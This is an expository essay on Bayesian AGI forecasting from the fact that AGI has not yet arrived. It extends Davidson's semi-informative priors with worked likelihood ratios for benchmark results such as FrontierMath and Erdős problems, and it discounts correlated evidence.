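# Adding evidence of AI progress to AGI forecasts based on non-arrival

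## Forecasting AGI from the fact that it has not arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical software that could do more or less all the mental work people do. Estimates of when it might arrive can be based on surveys of researchers, calculations of the computing power it would need, or extrapolations from what current systems can do. One family of forecasts starts instead from the fact that people have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s and have not yet succeeded. A forecaster can combine this fact with a view about how hard the problem looked at the outset to calculate the probability of AGI by any future date. This calculation leaves out the evidence of what AI systems have achieved, and adding it afterwards is difficult.

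The best-known forecast of this kind is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In its thought experiment, someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually taken as the start of AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much computation went into AI research, and whether AGI exists. The question is what probability the person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by some later date. Davidson mostly uses the end of 2036, to make the result easy to compare with a twenty-year forecast that Open Philanthropy's chief executive published in 2016.

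AGI here means one or more computer programs that match any human at virtually every cognitive task and do the work at no greater cost than a person would. AGI could be a single system or a collection of narrow systems that together cover those tasks.

The method treats the history of AI research as a series of trials, each a unit of time or effort that might have produced AGI. In the simplest version, a trial is one calendar year. Every trial has the same probability of success, p, but nobody knows what p is. The forecaster therefore starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before any trial, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it on the results so far, which gives the posterior. The average of p over the posterior is the hazard rate for the coming year, the chance that AGI arrives in that year given that it has not arrived before. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative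 priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a plain-language guide to Davidson's work, warns against confusing this average with p itself. The model holds p constant, and only the estimate of p falls with each year that passes without AGI.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest recipe for such an estimate goes back to the eighteenth century. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces it from Thomas Bayes, whose essay appeared posthumously in 1764, to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who gave it the form that spread. Laplace assumed that, before any trial, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Suppose N trials then fail. For a given p, the probability of that record is (1 − p)^N, so the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)^N. High values of p lose nearly all their weight and low values keep most of theirs. The average is

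E(p) = ∫ p(1 − p)^N dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If r of m trials have succeeded, the same reasoning gives (r + 1)/(m + 2). One can read the extra 1 and 2 as imaginary data: before the real trials began, the forecaster has already counted one virtual success and one virtual failure. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 1,826,213 days, he offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would come up tomorrow, and Zabell remarks that he has perhaps had more ridicule for this than for anything else he wrote.

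For AGI the sum is short. Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the companion summary, starts the clock at the end of 1956, so that 1957 is the first trial and 64 trials have failed by the end of 2020. The chance of success in 2021 is then 1/66. If 2021 fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

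since each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That is about 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson does not believe this number, because the same formula gives implausible probabilities for the early years of AI research. With N set to zero, it gives 1/2. Someone leaving the Dartmouth conference in 1956 would have had to expect a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people knew it then. This early optimism also affects today's forecast. Laplace's rule lowers the probability of AGI next year only because of the failures so far, whereas a sensible forecaster had reasons for doubt before any of those failures. Davidson compares it to looking at a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for about another month.

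Another fault is that the answer depends on the length of a trial, and nothing in the problem requires that length to be a year. Using two-year trials lowers the chance of AGI in the first decade to 83%, and using monthly trials raises it to 99%.

### Davidson's generalisation

Davidson keeps the trials and the unknown constant p, and replaces Laplace's flat prior with a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters that behave like counts of virtual successes (a) and virtual failures (b). After n real failures the average of p is a/(a + b + n). Before any failures it is a/(a + b), which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. Write g for its inverse, (a + b)/a, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by a:

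E(p) = 1/(g + n/a).

Laplace's rule is the special case with g = 2 and a = 1. The new form is useful because its denominator separates two sources of doubt. The term g reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone tried, and n/a reflects what people have learned from the failures since. When a = 1, the two are interchangeable. Someone who started at 1/10 and saw ten failures has the same forecast as someone who started at 1/20 and saw none, and both will react in the same way to whatever comes next.

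The first-trial probability is the most important input and has the weakest support. Davidson estimates it from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and after allowing for having picked successes, he cautiously estimates a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of effort. That corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggests a ceiling of about 1/130. Avoiding a forecast of too many simultaneous breakthroughs across all the technologies science is currently pursuing suggests staying below 1/100. Famous mathematical conjectures, which he considers the least relevant class, are resolved at a rate of about 1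 in 170 per year. From these classes, he settles on a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Davidson uses the term "semi-informative prior" for the result of setting the inputs this way, from common sense and reference classes.

The number of virtual successes determines how quickly the estimate falls as years pass without AGI. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty years without AGI lower the estimate to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks the first drop is far too large, since fifty failures are not very surprising at odds of 1 in 100, and the last too small. He settles on values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. Using 1 also makes the median easy to calculate,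 because with a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. At 1/300, the median wait is 299 years. The waiting times follow a beta-geometric distribution, which has a very long tail, with about 20% of the probability beyond 1,200 years.

The remaining choice is the regime start-time, the date before which the failure to develop AGI is not useful evidence. Moving it has a fairly small effect on the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% if the regime starts in 1956, 4.1% if it starts in 1945 with the digital computer, and 4.8% if it starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Starting in 5000 BC lowers the estimate to 0.22% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the 1990s, but only to 3.1% when Davidson weights ancient years by how much technological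 progress they contained.

The calendar-year version gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's headline estimate is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%; for 2100 it is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. The headline estimate differs because it blends the calendar-year rule with others in which trials speed up as the number of researchers or the amount of computation grows, and because it gives some weight to AGI being impossible. In every variant, the failure to build AGI by 2020 counts against very confident forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, but it cannot by itself justify a probability much below 5% by 2036. Within this framework, anyone who gives a probability that low must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

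### Two meanings of "time-invariant"

The results of Laplace's rule depend on the length of a trial, but this can be fixed without reference classes. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They have the same data but disagree because a flat prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade is a different belief from a flat prior on the chance per year.

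The cure is to keep cutting. Divide T empty years into N equal pieces and apply Laplace's rule to the pieces. The next t years contain Nt/T pieces of the same length, and the chain of fractions cancels as before, so the chance of no arrival in those years is

(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1).

Setting N to 1 or to 10, with t equal to T, reproduces the two seismologists' answers. As N grows without limit the added ones cease to matter, and the expression settles at

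1/(1 + t/T).

Sevilla and Erdil derive the same formula from a continuous model in which events occur at an unknown rate λ. A prior that looks the same whether time is measured in years or months must be proportional to 1/λ. After T years without an event, the posterior is proportional to e^(−λT)/λ, which is unusable because its total weight near zero is infinite. Adding one virtual success cancels the 1/λ and leaves the density Te^(−λT). The probability of another t years without an event at rate λ is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the density gives T/(T + t), which is 1/(1 + t/T) again. They acknowledge that the virtual success makes very low rates unlikely, so when there is good reason to expect a long wait, the rule is a poor guide until many years have passed without an event.

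AGI is such a case. With T = 64 and t = 16, the rule gives 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%, the same as Laplace to the nearest percentage point. Fixing the units therefore doesn't make the forecast less optimistic. Whatever T is, the rule gives a 50% chance of arrival within another T years. Davidson objects that the chance of success in the next year after one year of failure would then equal the chance of success in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure.

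The two approaches are closer than they look. With one virtual success, Davidson's formula puts the chance of no arrival in the next t years at

1/(1 + t/(g + n − 1)).

Choosing a first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as applying Sevilla and Erdil's rule after adding 299 years without AGI to the years that actually passed. Sevilla and Erdil consider reference classes a solid choice where they exist, but would like a more rigorous argument for the number of virtual successes.

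"Time-invariant" in Sevilla and Erdil's title means that the forecast is the same whether time is measured in months or years. Davidson gets the same property by fixing the chance of AGI over some period, say 10% in the first twenty years, and lowering the first-trial probability as the trials get shorter. But the phrase could just as naturally describe an assumption that Laplace, Davidson, and Sevilla and Erdil all make, that the underlying chance of success is the same in every period, in 1960 as in 2026. Evidence of progress bears on this assumption, which a change of units does not affect. If research is getting closer to AGI, the hazard rate ought to rise, but in a model with a constant chance, a year without AGI can only lower the estimate.

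Davidson grants that a constant chance is unrealistic but argues that it makes little difference to the results. He compared his rule with a model in which AGI needs several steps in sequence, fitting both to give the same probability for the first hundred years of effort. After about fifty years, their yearly chances agreed within a factor of two. The sequential model, however, included no information about how many steps remained, so it left open the possibility that there was only one. Davidson says that the conclusion is plausible only for a forecaster who stays agnostic about how far away AGI is. His defence is reasonable for the person in isolation, but it no longer applies once that person can look at the AI systems.

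### The baseline figure

With one virtual success, the chance that AGI arrives within the next t years, after n empty ones, is t/(g + n + t − 1). At the end of 2020, with 64 failures behind and 16 years to go, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave

16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 = 4.2%.

At the end of 2026 there are 70 failures and 10 years to go:

10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379 = 2.6%.

The denominator is the same both times because each passing year moves from the future column to the past column. The 2.6% is a useful baseline because it rests on few inputs, anyone can recompute it, and we can measure the effect of a method for adding evidence of progress by how far it moves the number. The next table gives the same calculation for other first-trial probabilities, all with one virtual success and a 1956 start.

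| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as of end 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of end 2026 | Hazard rate for 2021 | Hazard rate for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 1/66 | 1/72 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 1/114 | 1/120 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 1/164 | 1/170 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1/364 | 1/370 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.93% | 1/1064 | 1/1070 |
| 1/3000 | 0.52% | 0.32% | 1/3064 | 1/3070 |

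The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes almost entirely from the shorter window, and very little of it from six more years without AGI. At the end of 2020, a forecaster would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 10/373, or 2.68%. At the end of 2026, the ten-year chance is 10/379, or 2.64%. The hazard rate fell from 1/364 to 1/370, a relative drop of less than 2%.

The rule produces that tiny drop however much AI improved between those dates, as long as AGI did not arrive. Suppose every AI system had stopped improving at the end of 2020, or that by the end of 2026 the best systems had matched people at every cognitive task but one. In either case, the person in isolation would have heard "no" six times, and the calendar-year rule would put the chance of AGI in 2027 at 1/370.

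### What Davidson left out, and why

The blindness is deliberate. Davidson lists the kinds of evidence that the forecast may not use:

- the achievements and methods of AI research, including extrapolations of progress and comparisons between AI systems and people (even the mild remark, in 2021, that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off);
- estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come;
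- estimates of the computation that AGI would require;
- analogies between the design of AI systems and the brain;
- AI researchers' beliefs about when AGI will arrive;
- physical limits and theorems from computer science.

The forecaster may use only background knowledge that does not depend on how anyone might build AGI. This includes knowing that a serious field has pursued AGI since 1956, that science has a good record with ambitious goals, that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle, that it would have an enormous impact, and how fast the inputs to research have grown. However, some versions that count computation rely on estimates of how much computing a brain does, which Davidson admits departs from the spirit of the exercise.

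Davidson justifies this approach with a distinction he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A forecaster taking the inside view works out the steps to a goal and estimates how long each will take, while one taking the outside view looks at how long comparable projects have taken. For AGI, the inside view requires hard judgements about a complicated subject, and the forecaster may be wrong about what the steps are. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra was already working on an inside-view study for Open Philanthropy, on the computation needed to train a sufficiently capable system. A second estimate that shared none of her study's assumptions would be useful, and could serve as a starting point to adjust up or down. Davidson does not present it as a final answer, and he acknowledges that for some readers the excluded evidence is the most important.

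Davidson guessed in 2021 that this evidence would move the estimate in different directions. The distance between that year's systems and AGI was a reason to lower the probabilities for the next few years, while expert surveys and, to a lesser degree, Cotra's draft were reasons to raise them for the coming decades. Economic history could support either change. He worked out only one adjustment in numbers, for people who felt sure that AGI was still some years off, which was to count those years as failures in advance. Ruling out AGI through 2025 cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Extra failures can only lower the hazard rate, and the model has no input designed for the view that recent systems have brought AGI nearer. Someone who holds that view would have to revise the first-trial probability, even though that number represents how hard the problem looked in 1956.

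## Likelihood terms for observed progress

A forecaster who thinks that recent AI systems have brought AGI nearer, or have shown it to be further off than people hoped, needs somewhere in the calculation to put that belief. Bayes' theorem has a place for it. Let T be the year in which AGI arrives and E the progress observed up to the end of 2026. For every later year t,

P(T = t | E) ∝ P(T = t) × P(E | T = t).

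P(T = t) is the prior, which here already includes 70 years of non-arrival. P(E | T = t) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this much progress by 2026 if AGI arrives in year t. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The posterior probability of each year is the product of the prior and the likelihood, scaled so that the probabilities for all years add up to 1. Because of this scaling, only the likelihood's relative size across arrival years affects the result.

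AGI in 2034 and high test scores in 2026 would both depend on things nobody yet knows, such as how many hard problems remain and how much progress current methods will allow, so each is evidence about the other. The formula can therefore condition on the later event without implying that it causes the earlier one.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the baseline rule assigns 2.6% to AGI by the end of 2036, 18.7% to AGI from 2037 to 2126, and 78.7% to AGI later or never. Suppose a forecaster judges the progress up to 2026 to be ten times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it arrives after 2126 or never, and five times as probable if it arrives from 2037 to 2126. Multiplying the initial probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives 13%, 47% and 40%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises fivefold, but most of the probability removed from the last category goes to the period from 2037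 to 2126.

### Why a constant-rate model has no such term

If the yearly chance p of AGI were known, the probability that it arrives in the k-th year from now would be p(1 − p)^(k−1), however many years had already passed without it. Statisticians call such a waiting time memoryless. With p known to be 1/300, the chance of AGI within ten years is 3.3%, whether the forecast is made at the end of 1956 or the end of 2026. Davidson treats this as the limiting case of his own rule, with an infinite number of virtual successes, and objects that even 10,000 years of failure would not make such a forecaster more doubtful. In his preferred version, non-arrival lowers the forecast only because p is uncertain and each failure is evidence that it is small.

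The model provides even less basis for updating on progress than on non-arrival. Each trial either succeeds or fails, with no partial success. Calculating P(E | T = t), the probability of the observed progress given arrival at time t, requires an account of what AI research looks like in the years before it succeeds, which the model lacks. A forecaster can add an assumption that links progress to the success probability p, for instance that fields with a high p tend to produce impressive results early. But given p, the progress is equally likely whatever the arrival date, so it can affect the forecast only by changing beliefs about p.

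That route works, up to a point. After 70 failures, the belief about p is a beta distribution with 1 success and 369 failures. If the observed progress is twice as probable when p is twice as high, the update multiplies this distribution by p, which is the same as adding one success to the count. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

1 − (369 × 370)/(379 × 380) = 5.2%,

about double the baseline.

The problem is clearer with larger updates. For a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, (1 − p)^10 has to equal 1/2, which makes p about 6.7% a year. But p is constant, so it was also 6.7% in 1957, and the chance of no AGI in the following 70 years was (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. Anyone who reaches 50% this way has to believe that AI researchers have been very unlucky. People who are impressed by recent systems usually believe instead that the chance was negligible in 1960 and is substantial now, which a constant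 p can't represent.

The alternative is to attach the likelihood to the arrival dates, as in the three-period example. The arithmetic is just as easy, but this replaces the model. If progress is evidence about the date even when p is known, the trials no longer have a constant chance of success, and the old rule only supplies a starting distribution.

### The odds form

For a yes-or-no question such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, Bayes' theorem is simplest in odds:

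odds after = odds before × P(E | AGI by 2036) ÷ P(E | no AGI by 2036).

The quotient at the end is the likelihood ratio. The baseline figure of 2.6% is 10/379, or odds of 10 to 369. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 100 to 369, a probability of 21%. Reaching 50% takes a ratio of about 37, and reaching 90% takes about 332. Evidence that is half as probable if AGI is near as it is otherwise lowers the figure to 1.3%.

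How far a given ratio moves the forecast depends heavily on the first-trial probability.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, before progress | After a likelihood ratio of 10 | Ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 46% | 12 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 37% | 17 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 21% | 37 |
| 1/1000 | 0.93% | 8.6% | 107 |
| 1/3000 | 0.32% | 3.2% | 307 |

Across Davidson's preferred range, from 1/1000 to 1/100, the likelihood ratio needed for an even chance varies by a factor of six. Two people who agree on the strength of the evidence can therefore still reach probabilities of 9% and 37%.

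"No AGI by 2036" includes arrival at any later date, whether 2037 or the year 3000, and under the baseline rule about four-fifths of its probability lies after 2126. Recent progress favors AGI in the 2030s much more strongly over AGI in a distant century than over AGI in the 2040s. In the three-period example, the ratio was 10 against the far future but only 5.7 against everything after 2036. The odds form uses 5.7 because it compares AGI by 2036 with no AGI by 2036.

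### Eliciting a ratio

The likelihood ratio has to be a judgement, because there are no past AGI arrivals from which to count how often a given test score came before one. A careful way to estimate it is to choose a measurement that will be available soon, such as a test score at the end of this year, and ask the forecaster for two probability distributions over the result, one assuming AGI will arrive by 2036 and one assuming it won't. Once the result is known, the ratio is its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. The forecaster has to give both distributions before seeing the result, because afterwards people tend to find that whatever happened fits the view they already held.

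Mathematics is a good example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a benchmark of original problems written and checked by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had joined a panel of forecasters, estimated that the best system would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

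Todd's forecast for the test was badly wrong, by 62 percentage points, but a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from that miss. The ratio requires two conditional forecasts, one assuming AGI is near and one assuming it is far off, and his 32% was unconditional. Suppose a forecaster had given a score of 94% or more a 2% chance if AGI was far off and a 6% chance if it was near. The ratio would be 3, and the baseline would rise from 2.6% to 7.5%. If the forecaster had given it a 2% chance in both cases, the result would have been just as surprising, but the baseline would have stayed at 2.6%.

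How surprising the evidence is limits how much it can raise the forecast. Since P(E | AGI by 2036) cannot exceed 1, the updated probability cannot exceed the prior divided by P(E), the overall probability the forecaster gave to the evidence. A result that seemed as likely as not can at most double the 2.6% prior. Moving from 2.6% to 50% requires evidence that the forecaster gave a probability of about 5% or less.

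It therefore matters whose expectations one uses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath in 2025 and an outcome of 40.7%, so someone who held the median view should have updated little. Partway through the same year, Todd forecast a lower score for a full year later. He and the median forecaster could draw the same conclusion about AGI from the 2025 result only if they also disagreed about something else.

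Todd's account of his mistakes helps separate the part of the surprise that bears on AGI from the part that doesn't. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend was more likely to hold if AGI is near, so this part of the surprise has a likelihood ratio above 1. He also misread the shape of the curve. He writes that with steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting something more like 10% to 12%. He would have made that mistake whether AGI was due in 2035 or 2235, so the part of the surprise it caused has a ratio of 1.

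The test also changed. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. The 40% score came before this revision and the 94% score after it, so they probably come from different versions. If every error had caused a correct solution to be marked wrong, no system could have scored above 58% on the old version. The true effect was presumably smaller, but fixing the errors would have raised scores regardless of when AGI arrives. The revision does not affect the result for Todd's forecast, because systems had already passed his 32% on the old version a year early.

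Testing conditions can matter as much. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two scores for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of the problems with a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11% using its own set-up. If a forecaster specifies only "the FrontierMath score", the result could differ threefold for reasons unrelated to AGI.

### Announced successes

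Solutions to open problems look like stronger evidence than test scores, because a system can't have seen the answers beforehand. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He also writes that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had given a Millennium-type result a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

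*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, takes up the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that developers announce successes but not failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems the systems attempted. Forecasters observe only the announcement, so the likelihood ratio should compare how probable the announcement is if AGI is near with how probable it is if AGI is far. If a company tries thousands of open problems and publishes the ones it solves, at least one announcement is nearly certain in either case, and the ratio for "AI has solved an open problem" is close to 1.

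Fixing the list of problems in advance removes this bias. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty. All 68 were open in August 2026. Five AI systems, working without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem, tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Two solutions on that budget may still be far more than a forecaster would have expected if AGI were a century away. The forecaster can put a probability on two or more successes out of 68, which is impossible when the number of attempts is unknown. Selection also explains much less of the Millennium Prize result, since that list has only seven problems and dates from 2000.

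### Correlated results

Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the arrival date. If ten benchmark results were independent in this way and each had a ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 2^10, or 1,024, which would raise the baseline from 2.6% to 96.5%. Few people would accept that conclusion from ten modest results, because the results are not independent. Todd says he was wrong about the Millennium problems partly because he did not expect such fast progress on FrontierMath. Multiplying a separate ratio for each would count much of the same surprise twice.

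A standard formula shows how much to discount. Suppose there are n results, all with the same spread σ² around what the forecaster expected, and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent results would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent results:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

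If the errors are normally distributed with correlation r between each pair, and AGI being near would raise the expected score equally on every benchmark, then the combined likelihood ratio for n equal results is the ratio for a single result raised to the power m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). For ten benchmarks with r = 0.8 and a single-result ratio of 2, m is 10/8.2, or about 1.2, and the combined ratio is 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

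| Correlation between results | Effective number of results | Combined ratio | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 96.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 12 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.1% |

As n grows, m rises toward a limit of 1/r. With r = 0.8, even a thousand benchmarks would count as at most 1.25 independent ones. The combined ratio falls fastest at the top of the table, where a correlation of only 0.2 removes almost 99% of it.

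Benchmark scores clearly tend to move together. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many of them onto a single scale, which would be pointless if they moved independently. But a model's performance also varies by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the overall index, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software engineering version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is behind it overall, at 164, but ahead on software engineering, at 167. One common factor therefore explains only part of the pattern. These scores alone do not give a value for r.

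A correlation computed across AI models would also be the wrong one to use, because scores on almost any two benchmarks rise together as newer models replace older ones. The r in the formula is the correlation between the forecaster's errors on different tests, given the arrival date. A forecaster can estimate it by comparing how far past forecasts missed on each test. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath, 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. These uneven misses suggest a correlation well short of 1. Todd's own misses look more alike. He forecast 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and systems reached 53% by the end of 2025. A few misses from one or two years cannot settle the value of r, and the table changes sharply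 between 0.2 and 0.8, so a forecaster would do better to report results for several values than to pick one.

### Evidence that points to later dates

If a result would raise the probability of AGI by 2036, its absence must lower that probability, because the average of the possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each was, must equal the prior. The decrease can be much smaller than the increase. The forecaster who put the chance of a FrontierMath score of 94% or more at 6% if AGI was near and 2% if it was far would have lowered the baseline only from 2.6% to 2.5% if that score had not been reached. The absence of a rare sign of near AGI is very weak evidence for delay, even though its appearance would be strong evidence that AGI is near. Stronger evidence for delay has to come from the absence of things that near AGI would make probable.

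Davidson's appendix on other evidence contains an argument of this kind. In 2021 he saw many domains in which AI systems were not close to human performance, such as being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and doing scientific research. Progress was fast, but he did not think it was fast enough to close those gaps in the next few years. He says the weight of this evidence should depend on the size of the gap, the speed and steadiness of progress, and how confident one is about each, but he gives no likelihoods. His examples also show how quickly such evidence can become outdated, since by 2026 AI systems were producing original mathematics.

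The adjustment he did compute is a crude likelihood term that assigns zero to every arrival date through 2025 and the same positive value to every later date. It cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Under the calendar-year rule alone, it lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 11/379, or 2.9%. His blended estimate falls by a larger proportion, partly because each additional failure shifts weight away from the rules that put the most probability on early arrival.

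Those five years have since passed, and the baseline figure already counts them as failures. Someone who is certain at the end of 2026 that AGI will not arrive before 2030 can add three more failures in the same way and get 7/379, or 1.8%. Such certainty is rarely justified, but a likelihood can make early arrival less probable without ruling it out. If the gaps in current systems are a fifth as probable given arrival in 2027, 2028 or 2029 as given arrival at any later date, the result is 2.0%. Neither version changes the forecast for 2036 much, because seven of the ten years are unaffected.

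Davidson recommends moving one's probability towards the figure from expert surveys, and moving it further the more one trusts that figure. This is averaging, whereas a Bayesian update would use the probability of those survey answers if AGI was near and if it was far. Averaging also makes it easy to count evidence twice, because when experts raise their forecasts after seeing the FrontierMath scores, those forecasts contain much the same information as the scores.

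The same result, with the same likelihoods, can correctly move one forecaster to earlier dates and another to later ones, depending on where they started. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then rapidly become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 put it nearer 75%. At 65%, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect further delay from slower growth in computation and staff. Suppose this pace is most probable if AGI arrives around 2030, less probable if it arrives in 2027, and least probable if it takes centuries. A forecaster who started with most of their probability on 2027 should then move to later dates, and one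 who started from the baseline rule, with most of their probability after 2126, should move to earlier dates.

### When people dispute whether AGI is already here

The calculation so far treats non-arrival as a plain fact. This becomes harder to do as AI systems take on more work, because two people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI exists. Some of that disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 applies to his own definition. If existing systems already satisfy someone's looser definition, that person has observed a different event, which does not change the forecast for AGI as Davidson defines it. The prior and the observation should therefore use the same definition.

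Disagreement can remain after everyone has adopted the same definition. The standard of matching people at "virtually any" task is vague, and nobody has tested every task or compared every cost. A forecaster can then put some probability q on AGI having already arrived. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 becomes

q + (1 − q) × 2.6%.

With q at 5%, this is 7.5%, and most of it comes from q.

The trial model offers little support for a q of that size. Given no AGI by the end of 2025, it put the chance of arrival in 2026 at 1/369, or 0.27%. Raising that to 5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 19, which has to come from evidence of what the systems can do. A forecaster who has used that evidence to set q should not use it again at full strength to raise the chance for the next ten years. Whether the disputed year, 2026, counts as a failure hardly matters, because leaving it out of the record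 only changes the hazard rate for the following year from 1/370 to 1/369.

Forecasters mostly still treat AGI as a future event. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on a panel that was still giving dates for AGI and naming factors that might enable or block it.

### Repair or replace

Some readers of Davidson's work think these additions to the trial model are not worthwhile. They think invention is so unlike a series of trials with a constant chance of success that any number derived from the model is useless. In their view, the earliest attempts at an invention have almost no chance, later ones have little more, and once the prerequisites exist, success soon becomes almost inevitable. They give the example of the electric light bulb, which thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on for centuries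 without success because they lacked the materials and the theory.

Defenders of the model reply that Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament was largely trial and error. He tested thousands of plant materials and had no strong reason to expect more from the next than from the last. Critics answer that Edison came late in the bulb's development. Humphry Davy had made electric light at the start of the nineteenth century, and others had patented incandescent bulbs decades before Edison. The critics have the stronger historical argument, because a constant chance of success can describe a few months of testing filaments, but a forecast of AGI applies it to the whole period since 1956.

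Davidson compares his rule with a several-step model and suggests that people troubled by the constant chance could start counting trials later. He also argues that one can discard the trials and treat the resulting curve, the probability of AGI in each future year as seen from 1956, as a direct statement of ignorance about how long the task will take. The first-trial probability then sets the curve's initial height, and the number of virtual successes sets how slowly its tail declines. He expects any other reasonable curve with the same inputs to change the probability for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

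Davidson allows one exception, a model that singles out the years from 2021 to 2036 as especially likely or unlikely to bring AGI. He thinks nobody in 1956, starting from deep uncertainty, could have had grounds for that. But evidence of progress does single out particular years, so his defence works for the prior but not for the forecast after the update, where the factor of two no longer holds.

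He also describes cases in which a forecast like his would be valid but not worth making. Nobody needs one for the release of the next iPhone once Apple has announced the date. Such a forecast is also of little use when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come, as with the number of transistors on a chip, or when unmistakable signs would appear long in advance, as with a large settlement on Mars. The dispute depends largely on whether AGI resembles the Mars settlement. If it does, AGI has almost no chance of arriving before the signs appear, and once they appear, a forecaster can learn far more from them than from the number of years without success.

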